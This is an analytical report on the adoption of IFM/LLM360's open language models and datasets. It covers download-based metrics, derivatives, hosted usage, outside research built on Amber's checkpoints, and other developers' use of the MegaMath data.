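D is the number of downloads that model *m* has *t* days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at that age among leading models in the same size class, *b*. A score of 1.0 means that the model has matched the tenth-placed one. Lambert and Brand chose tenth place because a single very popular model can distort an average.

K2 Horizon 3.7B's name places it in the class of 1 to 5 billion parameters, but vLLM's list of supported models gives its full size as 5.06 billion. The table shows how many downloads it needed for a RAM of 1.0 and how Alibaba's Qwen3.5 4B did at the same age.

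| Days after release | Date for K2 Horizon 3.7B | Downloads needed for 1.0 | Qwen3.5 4B downloads | Qwen3.5 4B RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 September | 24,000 | 166,000 | 6.97 |
| 14 | 17 September | 84,000 | 751,000 | 8.93 |
| 30 | 3 October | 500,000 | 2.4 million | 4.80 |
| 60 | 2 November | 1.5 million | 6.3 million | 4.09 |

The 3.7B model has no published download count at any of these ages, so its actual RAM is unknown. If it had kept up 220 downloads a day for a week, it would have had 1,540, giving a RAM of 1,540 / 24,000, or about 0.06. This is only an illustration, because downloads often speed up after the first few days. The thresholds date from the second quarter of 2026, and Lambert and Brand update them quarterly.

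The evidence for K2 Horizon 36B-A4B is better. About four days after the launch, Hugging Face showed 2,230 downloads for the main version, 3,930 for a version in GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and 329 for a compressed version. RAM combines a developer's official versions, so the total is 6,489. Lambert and Brand's figures for other models imply a seven-day threshold of about 79,000 downloads in this class. Even if the total had doubled in the remaining three days, the model's RAM would have been only about 0.16.

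A model that starts slowly can still gain many downloads later. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads and a RAM of 0.59 after 90 days. By 23 May 2026, when it was less than 180 days old, it had 16 million downloads, the fourth-highest total among the largest models. The increase could reflect new users or automated systems, and the download count alone doesn't show which. K2 Horizon's downloads could also jump late, but IFM lacks the large following that DeepSeek already had.

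### Derivatives

A derivative is a model made by further training or adapting another one. It is stronger evidence of use than a download because making one takes work. Lambert and Brand identify derivatives from a label on Hugging Face that names the parent model. They include only those with more than five downloads and leave out copies that just convert a model to another file format.

Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11% by February 2026. Lambert and Brand give no figure for IFM. The account move may also complicate future counts, since older derivatives may still list LLM360 as the owner of their parent model.

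IFM has added slightly to Qwen's lead, because K2 Think is a derivative of Qwen2.5-32B. In one of their methods, Longpre and colleagues credit downloads to the original base model, so K2 Think's downloads would count as Alibaba's. K2 Think V2 is a derivative of K2-V2, but IFM made both, so it is not evidence of outside adoption.

Outside developers converted K2 Horizon within days of its launch. DreamFoundries' *K2 Horizon 7B MLX 6-bit*, a compressed version for Apple computers, had 422 downloads in early September, and hermitdave's *K2 Horizon 7B oQ4e* had 196. Lambert and Brand's rules exclude both conversions, but the downloads suggest that some people wanted to run the model at home. K2 Horizon's new architecture makes it harder to adopt than a model that common tools already support. Some software cannot load it, hermitdave warns, and DreamFoundries used its own modified version of Apple's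 software.

### Hosted use

Many people use open models through a hosting company without downloading them. The best public data on this use comes from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models. It gave Lambert and Brand the number of tokens processed each month by the ten most-used open models. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of that traffic and the Chinese company Xiaomi had 27.2%. Almost all of Xiaomi's share came from a model released the month before. Meta's share had been zero since August 2025, although Llama was still second in total downloads.

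These figures predate K2 Horizon and omit any model outside the monthly top ten, so they can't show whether anyone was using K2-V2. Longpre and colleagues also caution that OpenRouter has a limited user base and favors models that aren't available through other services.

Artificial Analysis lists a hosted version of the K2 Horizon flagship at $0.00 per million tokens, and Baseten offers the smallest model (*K2-Horizon-0.9B*). Neither company reports how much these versions are used. If many people use the free version, the download counts understate the flagship's audience, perhaps by a lot, since few people own hardware that can run a 375-billion-parameter model.

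### Researchers as the intended audience

IFM's defenders can reply that downloads are the wrong way to judge a fully open project. Eric Xing told tbreak that "open source is much more than open weights" and said the purpose is to let others follow the method and reproduce the result. *K2-Horizon* presents the training data shared by four of the models as a way to run controlled studies. A researcher who downloads K2-65B's checkpoints once and studies them for a year adds less to the download count than an automated test that downloads them every night.

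This is a good defense of Amber and K2-65B, which IFM's predecessor released largely so that others could study them. The popularity of the TxT360 data also supports it. Openness brings little reward in the wider market, though. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

That argument is less convincing for K2 Horizon. IFM designed the smaller models to run on laptops, phones and even watches, and promotes the whole family for practical work with agents, so adoption by ordinary developers is a fair test. Developers who don't need the training data have little reason to choose K2 Horizon over a stronger Qwen model. Ai2 also makes its models for researchers and still gets far more downloads than IFM. Some of those downloads may be automated, but so may some of IFM's.

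## Citations and research that used LLM360 artifacts

At least five studies by outside researchers used checkpoints of Amber, a 2023 LLM360 model. None of the five used LLM360's CrystalCoder or K2 models. Several other developers have trained their own models on MegaMath, LLM360's mathematics dataset.

### Citation counts

A citation shows only that someone mentioned a paper. Comparing citations of IFM's papers with those of the Pythia, OLMo or Qwen papers would require counts from one index on one date, divided by each paper's age, since the LLM360 paper is two years older than the K2-V2 paper. No such counts are available for all these papers, so IFM's rank by citations is unknown.

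Even accurate citation counts for the LLM360 and K2 papers would miss part of IFM's influence. For example, *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for the Swiss model, credits MegaMath to the paper that introduced it, so that use doesn't add to those counts. IFM's papers also cite one another, as *K2-Horizon* does with the K2-V2 report, and these citations aren't evidence of outside influence.

### Studies of Amber's checkpoints

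Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, made the fullest use of Amber. They studied when a language model begins to represent distinctions such as true and false or toxic and harmless. They gave labelled sentences to all 360 Amber checkpoints and recorded the internal activations at each of the 32 layers. They then trained a linear classifier on each set of activations, for a total of 11,520 classifiers for each of five topics.

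The classifiers' accuracy rose early in pre-training and then fluctuated. The final weights alone would have shown that Amber represents these distinctions, but not when it began to. In IFM's own earlier tests, Amber's score on TruthfulQA, which measures how truthful a model's answers are, seemed to fall as training went on. Together, these results suggest that Amber's internal representations distinguished true statements from false ones even as its answers became less truthful.

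Qian and colleagues also used a checkpoint to make AmberChat, Amber's assistant version, more truthful. They calculated the average activation for truthful statements and subtracted the average for untruthful ones. They then added the difference, *v*, to the model's activations while it was writing:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* is the original activation at one layer and α sets the strength of the change. Taking *v* from a checkpoint halfway through pre-training raised AmberChat's score for answers that were both truthful and informative from 0.37 to 0.68. Using activations from AmberChat itself gave a score of 0.66, so most of the improvement didn't depend on having checkpoints. The method also lowered AmberChat's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 0.37 to 0.34.

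Qian and colleagues also needed LLM360's code and data for their last experiment. Amber's checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart, which is too far to show the very beginning of learning. So the researchers trained a new model from scratch with LLM360's published code and settings, on the data for the first checkpoint, and saved checkpoints more often. They estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the labels, such as true or false. Both quantities rose at first. Later the layers lost information about the input while still gaining information about the labels.

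Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale*, asked why benchmark scores are hard to predict from the amount of computation used in training. They used 13 Amber checkpoints along with models from four other families, including Pythia and OLMo. For each multiple-choice question, they measured how closely a model's score tracked its training compute. When the score was the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science test. They then considered only the answers on offer:

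p(correct among choices) = p(correct) / sum of p(choice) over all choices

With this score, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. The probabilities of the wrong answers also change during training, but not predictably. Marking each answer only as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. No correlation could have been calculated from the final Amber model alone, because it would have given a single data point. Schoelkopf was at EleutherAI, so Amber was useful even to the group that made Pythia.

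*The Fine Line* (2024) gives benchmark scores for nine Amber checkpoints from the first 100 billion tokens of training. Over that period, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending to a passage, rose from 38% to 60%, while accuracy on MMLU stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. This fits IFM's finding that Amber's MMLU score dipped before it rose. The final scores alone would not have shown that Amber improved so much earlier on HellaSwag than on MMLU.

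The two studies from 2025 relied on Amber less. In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models' activations at each training checkpoint predicted the brain scans of six people who had watched 8.3 hours of films and television. The predictions improved sharply after 1 to 10 billion training tokens, worsened until about 300 billion, and then improved slightly. The main results come from two versions of OLMo and a Japanese-English model called LLM-jp. They used Amber as a control, to check whether the pattern held for another model.

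Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Amber to test whether longer pre-training always produces a better assistant. After fine-tuning, the OLMo-1B checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to models becoming more sensitive as pre-training continues, so that they lose more performance when fine-tuning changes their weights by a given amount.

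Amber was unlikely to show this problem because its training ended at 1.26 trillion tokens. OLMo-1B deteriorated only after about 2.5 trillion, and the larger OLMo showed no such effect up to 3 trillion. In early 2024 Amber was one of the few modern models that researchers could study in this way, but a year later its short training run was a limitation.

IFM has done similar research itself. Its staff tested all 360 Amber checkpoints on four benchmarks and tracked how much training text the model had memorized. In *K2-V2*, they examined sudden jumps in the training loss, including those in parts of the run that they later abandoned and restarted, and found that most came in the first 40% of pre-training. This work shows what the artifacts make possible, but it isn't evidence that people outside IFM find them useful.

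### Why researchers choose Pythia or OLMo

Pythia's main advantage over Amber is that it comes in eight sizes rather than one, so researchers can check whether a result depends on model size and can start with a model that needs little compute. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used Pythia and a set of GPT-2 models from Stanford because both had checkpoints, were small enough for the available computers, and worked with TransformerLens, a popular tool for examining a model's internals.

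The known order of Pythia's training data is especially useful for research on memorization. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) continued training checkpoints from three sizes of Pythia with chosen passages inserted into the data. The setup was realistic because EleutherAI publishes the data in the shuffled order used for training. LLM360 also publishes the order of Amber's data, but Amber would have allowed the experiment at only one size.

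Pythia has also become more useful as more people have studied it. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses Pythia partly because others had already searched its training data for duplicated and memorized passages. The paper reports that Pythia doesn't provide optimizer states, although Liu and colleagues credited it with them in 2023. Without them, the researchers had to omit one term from their analysis and estimate another. The LLM360 paper lists optimizer states for Amber, so Amber might have suited this analysis better, but nobody had compiled the same catalogue of memorized passages for it.

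Researchers who want a more modern model usually choose OLMo. *Amuro and Char* (2024), a study of how pre-training affects fine-tuning, required a mainly English model trained in a single stage on more than a trillion tokens. Amber appears to meet those conditions, but the study used OLMo 1B, which takes much less compute to fine-tune repeatedly. For *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), researchers chose OLMo-2 7B because they considered it the best model under 10 billion parameters with enough checkpoints, then repeated the work on two sizes of Pythia. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) also used both OLMo and Pythia, and added models from Ai2's Tülu series to cover post-training.

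Apertus is now a rival too. Researchers used it alongside OLMo in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) and *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026). The table compares these models as research tools. The gaps between checkpoints for Pythia, Amber and K2 Horizon are averages, calculated from the number of checkpoints and the length of pre-training.

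| Model | Sizes | Pre-training tokens | Gap between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight, from 70M to 12B | 0.3T | about 2B tokens |
| Amber | 6.7B | 1.26T | about 3.5B tokens |
| Olmo 3 7B | 7B | about 6T | about 4B tokens |
| Apertus 8B | 8B | 15T | about 210B tokens |
| K2 Horizon (four models) | 3.7B, 7B, 32B, 36B-A4B | 22T each | more than 300B tokens |

Amber's checkpoints are as closely spaced as Olmo 3's, but Olmo 3 was trained for almost five times as long and is a far better model. Researchers now have little reason to choose Amber except to confirm a result on another model, as Nakagi and colleagues did.

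### Other developers' use of IFM's data and code

MegaMath has had a wider influence than any of IFM's models. It comes in several versions, including MegaMath-Web, a large collection of mathematical web pages, and Web-Pro, a refined set of 15 billion tokens. In IFM's own tests, reported in *MegaMath* (2025), a model trained on Web-Pro averaged 33.0% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 24.2% for one trained on the full web collection and 22.8% for one trained on Open-Web-Math, an older dataset about the same size as Web-Pro.

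The makers of Apertus used MegaMath-Web in the third of five pre-training stages, where it made up 260 billion of the 311 billion available tokens of mathematics. In the last two stages, they replaced it with the 15 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro. They also removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI training.

These are the amounts available, and the developers warn that training may not have used all of them. The third stage of the 70B model's training used 3 trillion tokens, with about 9.3 trillion available. If the developers sampled each dataset in proportion to its size, the model trained on roughly 80 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web and 15 billion of Web-Pro. Together, these would be less than 1% of its pre-training, but a large share of the mathematics in the later stages.

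Hugging Face used MegaMath in the second of SmolLM3's three pre-training stages. Mathematics made up 10% of that stage. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* lists MegaMath as one of three new mathematics sources but doesn't give the amount from each. The MegaMath data included question-and-answer text, rewritten pages from Web-Pro, and passages that mix text with code.

Ai2's use was less direct. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 first tested Web-Pro-Max, a version of MegaMath's web data that Wang and colleagues had rewritten with Llama. It improved the model, but Ai2 wanted to avoid the licence restrictions on Llama's output, so its researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3 to rewrite the Web-Pro pages dated after June 2023. The resulting dataset, MegaMatt, supplied 1.73 billion of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's mid-training, and about 9% of the mathematics tokens.

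In a short test run, MegaMatt raised scores by 8.0 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 13.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. CraneMath, which Ai2 made in a similar way from Hugging Face's FineMath, raised them more, by 18.5 and 27.4 points.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a later use of MegaMatt in a 16-billion-parameter model. The model's developers used Ai2's mid-training mix to train three variants, one of which included all of MegaMatt instead of Ai2's sample, and then averaged the variants' weights. MegaMath thus reached Instella-MoE after two rounds of processing by other organizations, a connection that download counts and lists of derivative models would not show.

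There is less evidence that outsiders use IFM's other datasets. TxT360 is downloaded often, but it isn't among the pre-training sources for Apertus or the mid-training sources for Olmo 3. Its clearest use is within IFM, which trained K2 Horizon partly on a second version of it. It is also unclear how much other developers use the Guru problems or Reasoning360, IFM's code for reinforcement learning. The best-documented outside use of LLM360's training code is still Qian and colleagues' partial rerun of Amber.

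### What K2 Horizon makes possible

K2 Horizon fixes Amber's two main weaknesses for research, its single size and short training run. IFM trained four of the models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe. Within each of two pairs, both models trained on identical batches of data, so any difference in their behavior can't come from the data or its order. Pythia already allowed this kind of comparison, but with far less training data and no mixture-of-experts model.

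The comparison between the ordinary 32B model and the mixture-of-experts 36B-A4B isn't perfectly controlled, because the 36B-A4B also has a new form of attention (the mechanism that relates the tokens in a text to one another) and 48 layers instead of 64. Researchers can compare the two designs as a whole, but can't attribute every difference to the use of experts.

K2 Horizon seems particularly well suited to following up the work of Springer and colleagues. During training, developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the model. Early and late checkpoints therefore differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of training. To separate the two effects, Springer and colleagues had to train their own models, with at most 90 million parameters, instead of using existing checkpoints. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) takes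 up the same issue with a similar fine-tuning method.

IFM largely avoided this problem by holding the learning rate constant to the end of pre-training for every K2 Horizon model except the smallest. Springer and colleagues found no damage in OLMo-7B models at 3 trillion tokens, but they left open whether it appears in models of that size after much longer training. Fine-tuning checkpoints of the 7B K2 Horizon model, which trained on about seven times as much data, could help answer that question.

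K2 Horizon is less useful for studying the start of training. Its checkpoints are on average more than 300 billion tokens apart, and the first two changes that Nakagi and colleagues observed ended within about the first 300 billion tokens. Unless IFM saved extra checkpoints early in the run, researchers will have to study that period with Pythia, OLMo or Amber.

There is no confirmed outside study of K2 Horizon's checkpoints yet. The memorization study from September 2026 used Pythia, and the October study of benchmark representations used OLMo and Apertus. Both probably began before K2 Horizon's launch, so it is too early to conclude much from their use of other models.
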